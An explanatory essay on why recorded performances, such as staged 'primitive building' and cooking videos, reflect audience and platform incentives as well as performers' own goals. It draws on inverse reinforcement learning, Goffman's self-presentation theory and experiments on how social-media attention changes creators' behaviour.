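# Recorded performances as evidence of audience and platform preferences rather than performer goals

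## Inferring goals from behaviour that was meant to be watched

A recorded performance is something a person does knowing that viewers will see the recording, such as cooking or exercising for a video. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists routinely infer what people want from what they do, because people tend to choose what serves their goals. But a performer chooses partly for private reasons, partly for the reactions they expect from viewers, and partly to suit the rules by which a platform such as YouTube or TikTok ranks videos and pays for them. Anyone who infers a goal from the recording gets a mixture of these influences, and may mistake it for what the performer cares about.

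"Primitive building" videos are a fairly extreme example. The genre grew out of Primitive Technology, a YouTube channel started in 2015, on which an Australian named John Plant silently makes huts, kilns and tools from what he finds in the wild. Many later channels film in Cambodia. In their typical video, a few men appear to dig a swimming pool or an underground house out of the forest floor with hand tools. In Newsflare's *How primitive survival videos are faked and leave horrific pollution*, a cameraman who had worked for one such channel said that a project takes at least a dozen people, including a director for the acting, and that machines do about 70% of the digging. He said that water that seems to come from a waterfall or a lake is brought in containers, and that the team hires an architect so that the structure will last "long enough to film in". Afterwards the crews leave, and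 the pools remain in the forest with stagnant water in them.

He is a single anonymous witness, and the report does not name his channel. Other outlets offer similar but less detailed evidence. Boing Boing's *Primitive building videos deemed fraudulent* (2022) relays an analysis by the YouTuber SunnyV2, who found excavator tracks in the footage. The technology site Gizmodo describes the builds as large projects with no apparent long-term practical use, and notes that people widely dispute how the crews make them. However, the team behind one Cambodian channel, Building Technology, maintains that it uses no machinery.

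The crew needed the pool to last only until filming ended, which is hard to reconcile with anyone having wanted a pool. Without a camera, they very likely would not have dug it. The hidden machinery is what annoys viewers, but it is weak evidence of the crew's goals, because many people who want a pool hire an excavator.

### From behaviour to reward

The standard vocabulary for this kind of inference comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents acting over time. A *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including how deep the hole is, how much daylight remains and whether the camera is running. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as dig, call in a loader or go home. The *environment dynamics* give the probability of each next state after an action (a loader deepens the hole faster than a shovel does, and rain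 may bring down a wall). The *reward* is a number for how good each step is by the agent's own standards, and the *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, usually a probability for each action in each state. A *trajectory* is a whole sequence of states and actions, and its reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps.

Reward inference means observing behaviour and trying to work out which reward would have made it a good choice. Its main technical form is inverse reinforcement learning. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and looks for a policy that earns a lot of it.

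The goal an observer infers depends heavily on how they believe the performer's actions produced the result. A viewer who takes a pool video at face value believes that three men dug for weeks with sticks, and so concludes that they valued the result more than the weeks of hard labour. If loaders did most of the digging, the footage would be identical, but the men would have put in less effort and the viewer would not have to assume they valued the pool as much.

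Inferring a performer's goals also depends on knowing what else they could have done. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of human feedback to a robot as a choice from a set of options. The set is visible when a person compares two trajectories, but when a person demonstrates a task, it contains every trajectory they could have demonstrated, and nobody observes it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan warn that an observer who gets this hidden set wrong may infer the reward badly. Viewers of a pool video imagine that the crew chose between digging and resting in the shade, but the crew could also have used a loader, had water delivered or made a different video that might have drawn more views.

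### The noisy-choice rule

People do not always take their best option, so an inference method needs some model of their lapses. The usual one is the noisy-choice rule, which the literature calls Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person picks option $c$ from a set $C$ grows with the exponential of its reward $r(c)$:

$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

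$\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is completely random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the person approaches always choosing the best option. We call the product $U(c) = \beta\, r(c)$ the option's utility.

Now take two options, $a$ and $b$, and divide the probability of one by the probability of the other. Both have the same denominator, which cancels, leaving $\exp(U(a))/\exp(U(b))$. The logarithm undoes the exponential:

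$$\ln \frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = U(a) - U(b)$$

The log-odds of the choice equal the difference in utility, so an observer can convert counts of choices directly into utility differences. Someone who picks $a$ half the time has a utility difference of zero. Picking it three times in four means odds of 3 to 1 and a difference of about 1.1, and nine times in ten means a difference of about 2.2. Adding the same amount to every option's utility leaves the odds unchanged, so the observer can infer how much she likes digging only relative to a specific alternative.

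An observer can apply Bayes' rule even to a single choice, as Jeon and colleagues set out. The observer assigns each candidate reward a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability of the choice under that reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. Rewards under which the observed behaviour would have been likely become more probable.

There are several arguments for the exponential form. Jeon and colleagues derive it for a person who settles for a good-enough option: among all the ways of choosing that come within a given margin of the best reward on average, the rule is the one that assumes least about the rest. A wider margin means a lower $\beta$. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists other justifications, including one on which working out the best option costs energy, but it also argues for looking at alternatives. Marketing researchers, for instance, often use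 random-utility models, in which a person's utilities wobble and the person then picks whichever option is highest at that moment. (If the wobble follows one particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel, the two approaches give the same formula.)

For performances, the rule's more serious weakness is that it treats errors as "noise". *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from people's comparisons of AI outputs, still presents the rule as the standard model of human decisions, but notes that a fixed $\beta$ treats every departure from the reward as uniform random error, with no room for systematic bias. An audience pushes choices in roughly the same direction whenever the camera is on, so collecting more footage will not average out its influence.

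*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), which proposes a replacement for the rule, argues that if a model of choice cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone. Suppose an observer knew that the pool builders had no use for a pool, and entered only that fact into the rule. The rule would predict that they leave the forest undisturbed. To get the prediction right, the observer has to include the viewers and the platform in the reward. An observer who leaves them out will wrongly infer that the builders want a pool very much.

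### Personal, audience and platform components

The reward behind a performance has three components. The *personal component* is the part that would remain if nobody were to see the recording: the pleasure of the work, the use of the result, and, with a minus sign, the sore back. The *audience component* depends on the reactions that the performer expects from viewers, such as approval or attention. The *platform component* depends on the platform's ranking and pay rules. In the simplest version they add up:

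$$U = U_{\text{personal}} + U_{\text{audience}} + U_{\text{platform}}$$

Adding the components is a simplification, since applause can make a dull job enjoyable and a pay cheque can spoil a hobby, but it is enough to show the problem. Suppose that, compared with staying at home, the digging itself is worth −3 to the builder, the expected admiration +1 and the expected income +4. The total is +2, so under the noisy-choice rule the builder digs about 88% of the time. Without the camera, only the −3 remains, and the builder digs about 5% of the time. An observer who has only the recordings would infer the +2 and conclude that the builder rather likes digging pools. A builder who valued the digging itself at +2 and had no interest in viewers or money would have produced the same record.

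An interview on the Asian news site Coconuts with Huong Raty, who makes cooking videos in Cambodia with his wife, Touch Polin, shows how the components look in practice. Their channels belong to the wider "primitive" genre, though they cook rather than build. Huong said he wanted to earn an income from YouTube and then went looking for a topic. Once he saw that viewers watched the cooking of large animals and skipped the desserts, he made more videos with large animals. He aimed at foreign viewers from the start because advertising to them pays more. He put the couple's earnings at US$10,000 a month or more, while Coconuts gives Cambodia's average monthly income per head as about $114.

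His preference for foreign viewers is about as clear evidence of the platform component as an interview can offer. A viewer in Phnom Penh and a viewer in Ohio may enjoy the video equally, but the platform pays different amounts for their views. His move away from desserts is harder to classify because his words fit two explanations. He may like pleasing people, which would belong to the audience component, or he may care about views only for the money they bring. He was dismissive when the reporters asked whether he tailored videos to YouTube's recommendation algorithm, so by his own account pay influenced him more than ranking did.

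During the same visit, filming changed how people worked. Polin cut and stripped a cassava root slowly and deliberately while her husband directed her from off screen. When the filming stopped, she went to sit in the shade and two men quickly sliced the rest. Someone who saw only the video would conclude that Polin likes to work slowly.

### Two senses of "performer's goal"

One could reasonably object to treating any of this as contamination, because some people want attention or money as sincerely as others want a pool. A man who digs a pool to get views online is pursuing his own goal, and an observer who infers that the filmed dig was worth his while is right.

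That is correct if "performer's goal" means *what moves the performer*, since all three components move him. But the phrase can also mean *what the performer would pursue unseen*, which covers only the personal component. The division depends on the rewards of an act, not on the performer's character. A vain man is still vain when the camera is off, but digging does nothing for his vanity if nobody will ever see the recording. His vanity therefore counts towards the audience component, even though it is entirely his own.

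Which sense matters depends on the observer's purpose. An observer who wants to predict the channel's next upload only needs to know what motivates the performer under the current audience and pay rules. But helping the performer in everyday life, or learning what people like him want in general, requires knowing what he would pursue if no one were watching. That is harder to find out, and it is the main question from here on.

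John Plant comes closest to a clear case of a performer filming something he personally wants to do. He told BBC News' *What is 'primitive technology' and why do we love it?* that he built his first small hut, of stone and wood, when he was about 11, and practised for years with nobody watching. He said the only difference now is that he sets up the camera and tripod before each task. He also lives off the channel's revenue, and once complained to Facebook that a single copied video had cost him A$39,000, so money clearly matters to him too. The years without viewers are still good evidence that he had a personal motive before any other, though we have only his word for them. They are weaker evidence that his motives haven't changed since. In the same interview, he credited his popularity to getting straight into the project without wasting the viewer's time, which suggests that he now makes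 some choices with viewers in mind.

Most performers probably sit somewhere between Plant and the pool crew. The founders of Building Technology told The Phnom Penh Post's *Hidden kingdom mud and clay enchants Siem Reap* that they wanted to earn some income for local people, show the builders' work to the world and entertain an audience. One of them, Tann Molly, also keeps a notebook full of design ideas, and began building animal huts after he came across three abandoned dogs. One underground chamber took the team about 130 days. Would they have dug it unfilmed? The income would have vanished, but some of the notebook might have survived. Unlike the crew in Newsflare's account, they are looking for ways to protect their buildings from the rain and hope to open them to visitors. (A visitor's delight stays in the personal component as defined above, because it does not depend on the recording.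 That is a little awkward, but the definition has to draw the line somewhere.)

### Why it matters for learning from public video

Researchers who want machines to learn human goals have good reason to look beyond formal demonstrations, because people "leak" information about their preferences all the time, as Jeon and colleagues put it. In their example, a robot sees a row of shoes at an entrance and can learn that people want tidy shoes, since somebody cared enough to arrange them. The same reasoning can fail with public video, even though it looks like an enormous supply of such leaks. Somebody also put great effort into building a pool that now lies abandoned in the Cambodian forest, but if they built it for a video, a robot would be wrong to infer that they wanted to swim.

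Sometimes the inferred goal is the opposite of what the performer's full behaviour would suggest. National Geographic's *How fake animal rescue videos have become a new frontier* describes people who force captive animals into danger to film a rescue, in pursuit of clicks and probably money. The footage shows someone working to save an animal, so an observer will infer that the rescuer values its safety. The footage omits the earlier part, in which someone puts the animal in harm's way, and that part supports the opposite conclusion.

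Human viewers can also misread the goals behind behaviour that was meant to be watched. Art Markman, a psychologist at the University of Texas, told BBC News that watching people build things makes viewers want to build things themselves, an effect called "goal contagion". Presumably this can happen even if the people on screen never had the goal. Marketers who infer tastes from popular videos, social scientists who use uploads as a record of daily life and engineers who train models on video all face the same difficulty. They can learn a good deal about what people do when others are watching, but will go wrong if they assume that people would do the same alone.

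## What self-presentation theory says about acting before an audience

Performers usually know that viewers will draw conclusions about them. Psychologists call the attempt to steer those conclusions *self-presentation* or *impression management*. The sociologist Erving Goffman (1956) gave the classic account in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*. He began with the observer, who cannot see a person's attitudes and has to infer them from words and behaviour. People also make inferences about the physical world, he wrote, but only other people will "purposely facilitate and hinder" the process.

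Goffman thought that some people calculate the impression they make, while others make one without noticing. Still others behave in a certain way because their group or position requires it, and want little from those present beyond vague approval. On video these people can look identical, but they would respond differently if the audience's tastes changed. For example, a cook who tastes the soup with a flourish because viewers like it would stop if they began to skip that part, but one who learned the flourish from his grandmother would probably keep doing it.

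### Front and back regions

Goffman took his vocabulary from the theatre. He called the place where people give a performance the *front region*, and the place where they knowingly contradict the impression it creates the *back region*, or backstage. One of his examples is a hotel in Shetland whose owners played middle-class hosts to their guests. In the kitchen, the owners and staff ate together on first-name terms, wet socks dried on the steaming kettle, and half-used pats of butter were reshaped and served again. The owners wanted the kitchen door shut, but the maids, who had less of an image to lose, wanted it open, partly because that made it easier to carry trays.

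Some of his examples show how reward inference can fail. In one shipyard, workers who heard that the foreman was coming would start tightening bolts that were already tight. An observer who applied the noisy-choice rule without knowing about the foreman would have to conclude, wrongly, that the workers cared a great deal about tightening bolts.

For a broadcaster, the back region is wherever the camera is not pointing. Goffman mentions announcers who would hold the sponsor's product up to the camera with one hand and, out of shot, hold their nose with the other to amuse colleagues, while viewers would see only an endorsement.

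Goffman admitted that the theatre was an imperfect model of ordinary life. Actors on a stage play to one another while the audience watches as a third party, whereas in a conversation the other participants are the audience. Filming an activity makes the audience a third party again. When Touch Polin stripped her cassava root for the camera, her audience was not there, and she could not see how they reacted.

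### Why people manage impressions, and which ones they choose

Goffman had little interest in individual motives, but psychologists soon began studying them. Leary and Kowalski (1990) reviewed the resulting experiments in *Impression Management* and divided impression management into two parts. *Impression motivation* is how much someone wants to control what others think of them. *Impression construction* is the choice of which impression to create and how. A new employee may be desperate to impress the boss and still have to decide whether to seem brilliant or agreeable.

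Leary and Kowalski hold that the basic motive is the same as for any other behaviour: people want to maximise expected rewards and minimise expected punishments. That makes it fairly easy to translate their model into the terms of reward inference, although they do not do so themselves. Let $y$ stand for a possible reaction from the audience, such as applause or ridicule. The audience component of an action $a$ is then

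$$U_{\text{audience}}(a) = \sum_y P(y \mid a)\, v(y)$$

Here $P(y \mid a)$ is the performer's belief about how likely the reaction is, and $v(y)$ is the part of the reward that reflects how much the performer would value it. Leary and Kowalski name three antecedents of impression motivation and five determinants of impression construction, and several of these involve both belief and reward.

| Factor | Reward or belief |
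|---|---|
| *Motivation:* relevance of the impression to the person's goals | Mostly belief: will this impression change anything I want? |
| *Motivation:* value of the desired outcomes | Reward |
| *Motivation:* gap between desired and current image | The desired image is reward; the current image is belief |
| *Construction:* self-concept | Both: what I can carry off is belief; pride and dislike of lying are reward |
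| *Construction:* desired and undesired identities | Reward |
| *Construction:* constraints of the role | Mostly belief about what others will punish, but reward if the person has come to share the norm |
| *Construction:* the audience's values | Belief |
| *Construction:* current and potential social image | Belief |

The factor in the first row depends largely on publicity, which means how likely others are to see the behaviour and how many of them might. It also depends on how much the person relies on the audience, which is why people flatter bosses more than friends. To illustrate the effect of the outcome's value, Leary and Kowalski cite work by Pandey and Rastagi in which people ingratiated themselves more with a job interviewer as competition for the job grew.

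The audience's values are the most likely source of a wrong inference, because they shape what the performer does and are easy to mistake for the performer's own. In an experiment by Mori, Chaiken and Pliner that Leary and Kowalski describe, women who thought a male lunch partner saw them as masculine ate less than women who thought he saw them as feminine. Inferring their appetites from how much they ate would have given the wrong answer. Huong Raty's switch from desserts to large animals may be a similar case. He learned something new about what viewers wanted, and his own reward could have stayed the same.

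People can manage the impressions they give without lying. Leary and Kowalski stress that people often project images that match how they see themselves, partly because they fear being found out and partly because most of them think lying is wrong. One study suggested that when people want to give an impression that conflicts with their self-image, they prefer leaving things out to lying. Anyone learning from a collection of videos can therefore get a false picture of how a person usually behaves, even if every clip is accurate.

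The model lists influences without weighting them, and Leary and Kowalski say researchers still need to find out how the factors combine. They also found it hard to tell whether many experiments had changed people's motivation, their choice of impression, or both. A job interviewer changes both, by controlling something the applicant wants and by making certain qualities relevant. A creator's new sponsor would presumably do the same.

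### The audience in the performer's head

The probabilities in the formula concern the viewers a performer expects, who may differ a lot from those who watch. The communication researcher Eden Litt calls the performer's mental picture of these expected viewers the *imagined audience*. In a face-to-face conversation, a speaker can correct this picture by watching the listener's face, but someone talking to a camera has to rely on memory, comments and guesswork.

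Performers often guess wrong about how an audience will react. Steinmetz, Sezer and Sedikides argue that earlier research portrayed people as skilled self-presenters, but that people commonly mismanage the impressions they make and fail to notice. One of the main causes they discuss is a failure to take the other person's perspective. Suppose a man boasts in his videos because he expects admiration, but viewers find him insufferable. An observer who puts the viewers' real reactions into the formula will conclude that he enjoys being disliked, or at best that he doesn't care what people think, even though he may care a great deal.

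Performers also have to imagine several audiences at once. Alice Marwick and danah boyd, who studied how Twitter users thought about their readers, used the term *context collapse* for the way social media merges audiences a person would normally meet separately. Goffman's performers could keep people who saw them in one role from seeing them in another, but a public video reaches friends, employers and strangers alike. According to *Self-Presentation in Social Media*, a review of the research, audiences also differ between platforms, and context collapse often makes it harder for people to make the impression they want.

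Context collapse can make a performer's tastes look blander than they are. For example, a woman who loves a certain rude joke may leave it out of a video that both her friends and her employer will see, because her employer's disapproval would matter more to her than her friends' laughter. She would tell the same joke at a dinner with friends. Someone who watches the video sees the result of this compromise and may wrongly conclude that she has a mild sense of humour.

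Bernie Hogan's *The Presentation of Self in the Age of Social Media* (2010) distinguishes *performances*, which take place live in a situation shared with an audience, from *exhibitions*, which consist of stored artefacts such as photos and old status updates. An exhibition needs a curator to decide which artefacts to show and to whom, and on social media the curator is largely the platform's software. An essay on The Society Pages makes a related distinction between people curating what they post, curating what they look at, and being subject to curation by others, "both human and machine".

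A published video is an exhibition in Hogan's sense, even if the filming felt like a live performance to the people in the room. The performer therefore has to predict two things, whether the platform will show the video and how viewers will react if it does. For any reaction that requires seeing the video,

$$P(y \mid a) = P(\text{shown} \mid a) \times P(y \mid a, \text{shown})$$

Even a performer with no interest in money has to care whether people see her videos, since a video that nobody sees wins no approval. This makes the audience's influence hard to separate from the platform's. If a singer shortens her songs because she thinks the ranking system favours short videos, the platform has changed her behaviour, even though she may want only the audience's approval.

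### How observers allow for the role

People have some sense that circumstances shape behaviour. The psychologist Harold Kelley's *discounting principle* holds that an observer should give less weight to one possible cause of an action when another plausible cause is present. For example, a customer should not conclude much about a shop assistant's mood from a smile, because smiling is part of the job.

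Edward Jones, Keith Davis and Kenneth Gergen tested a consequence of this in 1961. Students listened to a recorded interview with a man presenting himself as a candidate for a job as an astronaut or a submariner. The interview made clear that an astronaut should be content without other people and a submariner should be sociable. Some candidates fitted the description, while others gave answers that suited the other job. Listeners formed only moderate views of what the candidate was really like when he fitted the role, but gave more extreme ratings, with more confidence, when he went against it.

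A small calculation shows why this is sensible. Suppose that half of all candidates are outgoing and half are reserved. With no job at stake, outgoing people give an outgoing answer 80% of the time and reserved people do so 20% of the time. If a job adds 2 to the utility of an outgoing answer, the noisy-choice rule raises these figures to about 97% and 65%. A listener should then be only about 60% sure that a candidate who gives an outgoing answer is outgoing, but can be about 91% sure that one who gives a reserved answer is reserved. Without the job, the listener could be 80% sure in either case.

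Later evidence is less clear. *Information Cues and Attributions based on role behavior* calls the 1961 result classic, but criticises an attempt by Messick and Reeder to extend it. Their experiment did not separate how well a person fitted a role from the person's occupation, so occupation alone could have produced their results. In *Role Performance and Person Perception*, Colomy and Rhoades found in an experiment that behaviour in and out of role was about equally informative, with neither consistently ahead. The calculation allows for that result, because the advantage of out-of-role behaviour comes from the pressure to conform. When the pressure is weak, or observers think it is, the advantage disappears.

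The 1961 result is also hard to apply to video because the observer has to know what the role is. Observers in that study knew what a submariner should be like because the interview spelled it out. A creator who interrupts a cheerful cooking video to say how much she hates making cooking videos seems to be stepping out of role, but her viewers may watch her videos because of moments like that.

People also discount too little, a tendency psychologists call *correspondence bias*. They treat behaviour as a sign of a person's character or attitudes even when the situation is enough to explain it. In an experiment Jones and Victor Harris published in 1967, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even readers who knew that the writers had not chosen their side thought those who had defended Castro favoured him more than those who had attacked him. In the job example, a listener who forgot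 about the job would be 80% sure that the sociable candidate was outgoing, when the evidence supports only 60%.

Some roles can mislead more subtly by letting people choose what to reveal. A quizmaster who writes her own questions looks well informed because nobody asks her about anything she doesn't know. Creators similarly choose the task, the angle and the take, and viewers who don't account for this will overrate their skill and misread their goals.

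### Telling image from inner motive

Philip Tetlock and Antony Manstead argued in 1985 that even experiments would struggle to separate explanations based on impression management from those based on inner motives. The problem is easiest to see in research on *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort that people are supposed to feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. People who have argued for a view they reject often report afterwards that they agree with it more. The dissonance explanation is that they have changed their minds to relieve the discomfort, but Leary and Kowalski describe an impression-management explanation, in which people may only be claiming to agree so that nobody thinks them inconsistent or immoral.

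The obvious test is to let some of them answer anonymously. If the shift disappears, they were apparently managing an impression. But a defender of inner motives can say that anonymity also makes the act less binding, which leaves less discomfort to relieve. If the shift persists, a defender of impression management can say that participants did not trust the promise of anonymity, or that a habit they had formed in public carried over into private. Both replies are reasonable, and between them they cover every result. (Reward inference has a formal version of this difficulty, in which different mixtures of motives predict the same performance.)

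Leary and Kowalski nonetheless defend the distinction. Someone can protect a private self-image entirely in thought, whereas self-presentation always involves behaviour, and the two respond to different pressures. Perhaps the most useful evidence they cite is an experiment by Barry Schlenker (1975), who gave participants made-up scores for their social sensitivity, some high and some low. Participants who believed that others knew their score described themselves in line with it, while those who believed that only they knew it described themselves favourably whatever the score. Both groups had the same information about themselves, so a private wish to feel good cannot easily explain the difference. A public score might weigh more heavily on a person's own mind, but that seems a less natural reading. The experiment only concerned what people said about themselves, and it does not show how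 large the audience's influence is elsewhere.

Another approach is to create a situation in which the two motives would lead to different behaviour, which is a better test than comparing public with private answers. Gollwitzer and Wicklund (1985), in *Self-Symbolizing and the Neglect of Others' Perspectives*, took people who were committed to a particular identity, such as that of a female professional, and gave them social cues that favoured a conflicting self-description. They expected the need to affirm the identity to make people less responsive to the cues. But this design does not settle the dispute, which is partly about terminology, because Leary and Kowalski count publicly affirming an identity as a kind of self-presentation.

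*Distinguishing Intrapsychic From Interpersonal Motives in Psychological Theory and Research*, a more recent review, finds that researchers have conflated the two kinds of motive in work on topics including dissonance, self-esteem and authenticity. It therefore calls for studies designed to distinguish them.

Researchers can also ask people directly about their motives. Nezlek and Leary (2002) had participants describe their social interactions over a week and rate their self-presentational motives in each. But on Leary and Kowalski's account, people mostly monitor the impressions they make without consciously attending to them, so a creator who plays to the camera all day can sincerely deny it.

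### How private is backstage?

Goffman's account gives reasons to be cautious about interpreting a performance by what people do when it stops. Performers who share a backstage are an audience for one another. They want to seem loyal and disciplined to each other, and they may have to keep up morale by pretending that a bad show went well. Some people also feel obliged to relax backstage by being coarse and chummy, and Goffman suspected that this could be more of a pose than the performance itself.

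Being alone does not entirely free people from an audience either. People who live by a group's standards may treat that group as an audience even though it is never present. Goffman describes American mental hospitals that held fairly elaborate funerals for unclaimed dead patients, with a minister and a few officials playing all the parts and no relatives present. *Motivational Facets of the Self* similarly distinguishes three sources of the standards by which people evaluate themselves: other people, themselves and their reference groups. Only the standards that come from other people need involve anyone watching.

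So audiences can influence behaviour even backstage. Such behaviour can still count as personal, because the personal component excludes only what depends on viewers of the *recording*. The hospital staff would have held their funeral with or without a film crew, so their regard for absent onlookers would count as personal. A dancer's solitary rehearsal for a video might not, because the dancer might have no reason to rehearse if the video had no viewers, even though they will never see the rehearsal itself.

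It therefore matters whether the behaviour depends on the video, and switching off the camera does not settle that. Polin's retreat to the shade is decent evidence that she did not much like slow peeling, although her husband and the visiting reporters were still there. But the two men who finished the cassava off camera were presumably slicing it for the dish in the video, so their haste is weak evidence of whether they would have cooked it for themselves.

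## How viewers' attention changes what performers do

Huong Raty says he switched from desserts to large animals because of what people watched. Comparing popular creators with unpopular ones is a poor way to measure how common such changes are. Attention can lead people to post more, but posting more can also bring attention because it gives viewers more to like. Talent can increase both, since someone who makes good videos easily will probably make more of them and have more fans. A football final can also increase both by giving fans a reason to post and to read each other's posts.

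Researchers therefore look for cases where a lottery or an accident, unrelated to the performers, changes how much attention they get. A platform cannot hand out likes without faking them, because likes come from other users, but it can change how many people see a post.

### A lottery for attention

*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports a lottery of this kind among about 4.9 million Twitter users in September 2021. Twitter ranked posts by a relevance score, its estimate of how likely a given reader was to react to a post. For about two weeks, the experimenters multiplied the scores of posts from a random third of the users by 16, which moved those posts up other people's timelines. The users did not know about the boost and saw only the resulting *engagement*, meaning likes, retweets and replies.

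Boosted users received about 724 engagements on average, and the others about 269. In the two weeks after the boost ended, the boosted users spent about six minutes (1%) longer on Twitter than the others, who averaged 589 minutes.

To find the effect of a single engagement, Mummalaneni and colleagues treat the lottery as an *instrumental variable*: something that changes the suspected cause (engagement) and affects the outcome (time on Twitter) only through that cause. If this holds, dividing the extra minutes by the extra engagements gives the answer:

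$$\frac{5.976\ \text{minutes}}{455.6\ \text{engagements}} \approx 0.013\ \text{minutes per engagement}$$

This comes to about 0.8 seconds. But the average that Mummalaneni and colleagues prefer is 8.4 seconds, roughly ten times as much. The most likely reason is that the division gives most weight to the users whose engagement rose most. Suppose a star gains 900 likes and spends an extra 0.1 seconds on Twitter for each, while nine ordinary users gain one like each and spend an extra 10 seconds. Total time divided by total likes is 0.2 seconds, but the average of the ten people's seconds per like is about 9. In the Twitter lottery, too, most of the extra attention must have gone to a minority, because the median user received eight engagements whether boosted or not.

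The 8.4-second estimate comes from machine-learning models that use each person's country, past activity and other characteristics to predict how much engagement the boost would bring and how strongly the person would respond. The estimates vary widely, and for at least a quarter of users they are negative, which would mean a like makes them spend less time on Twitter. Some of that is probably noise. The top 1% of users spend an average of 2.36 additional minutes on Twitter per engagement, compared with 0.12 minutes for everyone else.

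Mummalaneni and colleagues describe this top 1% as well-connected people with older accounts who no longer use Twitter regularly. However, the largest coefficient in their model, by a wide margin, is for being in Mexico, which adds 1.94 minutes to a user's predicted response. A response of 2.12 minutes is enough to enter the top 1%, so the group may consist largely of users in Mexico. If so, something specific to Mexico that September could explain part of the group's apparently unusual appetite for attention.

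The lottery may also have brought boosted users more followers, who could have encouraged them to post more. Mummalaneni and colleagues found no systematic sign that this distorted their results, but could not rule it out. The possible distortion matters more for estimating the value of a like than for learning whether audiences change behaviour, because followers are an audience too.

### Going viral

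Srinivasan (2023), in *Paying Attention*, used chance variation in attention as well as random assignment. The chance variation came from Reddit, a site of topic-based forums where most people use pseudonyms and the site doesn't pay them to post. Attention there is unlikely to lead to money or fame, so if people respond to it, that is fairly good evidence that they want the attention itself.

Srinivasan searched over two billion Reddit posts for the first time each user "went viral", which meant receiving at least 21 upvotes (Reddit's likes), enough to put a post in the top fifth. The comparison group was random users around the time of a post that did not go viral. Srinivasan estimated the effect by subtracting the comparison group's change in output from the viral users' change, a method economists call *difference-in-differences*. Going viral raised output by 183% over the next 30 days,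 from roughly one post a month to three. The same method showed a 190% increase among about 9,000 TikTok creators, although some of them may have been hoping for money.

Srinivasan argues that improved skill doesn't explain why these users posted more, because their output jumped the day after the hit and then faded, whereas skill should grow gradually and last. That is a good answer to the skill explanation, but a burst of enthusiasm for Reddit would produce much the same pattern, and the viral users had already begun posting slightly more in the two days before their hit.

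Choosing posts at random avoids this problem. Srinivasan ran a network of over a thousand Reddit accounts that left short, positive, AI-written comments on randomly chosen posts. People who received three extra comments posted about 15% more over the following week than people who received none, but six extra comments had no detectable effect. Srinivasan suggests that six looked suspicious. Other users downvoted these comments more often and were 61% more likely to accuse the commenters of being bots. When Srinivasan split the posts by how well the comments were received, well-received comments raised output relative to badly received ones. The explanation is sensible, but Srinivasan looked for it only after seeing the result, and how a forum receives a comment may depend on the post it appears under.

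Srinivasan also concludes that the supply of posts is *concave* in attention, meaning that each extra unit of attention adds fewer posts than the one before. The main support comes from the viral posts. Users whose viral post drew between 21 and 26 upvotes increased their output about as much as users whose viral post drew more than 531. The comment results are weaker evidence because the effect vanishes at six comments, which is hard to interpret as merely levelling off.

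A concave response could easily mislead someone who studies only successful creators. If every creator studied already gets hundreds of likes per video, their output will barely vary with the number of likes. The observer may then conclude that these creators do not care about viewers, even though they might stop filming if their likes fell to zero.

Munger, in *On Social Media, Demand Slopes Upwards*, dismisses Srinivasan's percentages as "essentially meaningless". He argues that a post is not a stable unit in the way a dollar is, and that the figures could change whenever the platform or its users do. This is a good reason not to apply the 183% to YouTube. Effect sizes also vary a great deal between studies. In a Facebook experiment that Srinivasan cites, 10% more feedback produced only 0.7% more posts, and two smaller experiments on online contributors, which Mummalaneni and colleagues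 cite, found no significant effect. But Munger does not doubt the direction of the effect. He takes it for granted that producers respond to their audiences, and thinks they are much easier to influence than consumers are.

### Posting more and posting differently

Likes can lead a creator to post more of the same behaviour or to do something different on camera. The second response is a bigger problem for anyone inferring the creator's goals from the video.

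Changes in how often performers post can still distort a *collection* of videos. Suppose half of all cooks make desserts and half roast whole animals, and both groups post equally often. If only the roasters go viral, and post 183% more as a result, roasts will make up about 74% of the next month's videos. Nobody has changed what they cook, but an observer who counts videos will conclude that cooks prefer roasting.

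The Twitter lottery does not show whether people changed what they posted, because Mummalaneni and colleagues measured only amounts: minutes, active days, tweets and reactions given to others. Srinivasan did measure how well later posts were received. After people went viral, the average score of their posts did not change on Reddit, but likes per view rose by about 20% on TikTok. The rise could mean that creators had learned what viewers like, or that TikTok's algorithm had begun showing their videos to more sympathetic viewers. Srinivasan acknowledges that the algorithm affects the measure.

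An experiment in *The Attention-Information Trade-Off* (Serra-Garcia, 2026) provides better evidence on content. Serra-Garcia hired 149 freelancers to summarise scientific articles for the general public and randomly assigned each writer one of three goals. Some could earn a $5 tip if a reader correctly answered questions about the research, others if a reader chose to read more, and the rest if a reader thought the summary would be among the most shared. Assistants who did not know the writers' goals then broke each summary into separate pieces of information and checked them against the source material.

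| Average summary | Goal: inform | Goal: win clicks | Goal: be shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pieces of information from the source | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Pieces of information not in the source | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Summaries that describe the study's sample | 48% | 39% | 34% |
| Summaries that appeal directly to the reader | 15% | 32% | 41% |

Writers who wanted clicks or shares also used shorter, simpler text and far more exclamation marks. They did not make more factual errors, but they added material about why the research mattered to the reader and left out details of it, which resembles the preference for omission over lying that Leary and Kowalski described. These changes worked at least for clicks, which rose from 20% to about 25%.

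The tip was cash, so the experiment cannot separate a desire for attention from a desire for money. The writers were also working for a client and may have been more careful than people posting on their own accounts. To check this, Serra-Garcia compared the writers' headlines with real news stories, blogs and tweets about the same articles, and found broadly similar levels of accuracy.

Serra-Garcia also gave the same goals to a language model, GPT-3.5, in a side experiment that may be the most instructive part of the study for reward inference. Its summaries changed in broadly the same way, with simpler text and fewer details of the research, although it added almost nothing of its own. GPT-3.5 presumably had no preference of its own for clicks, so the change came from the instructions. A reader who saw only the finished summaries could not tell whether their author liked writing that way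 or was following instructions.

### Likes as lessons

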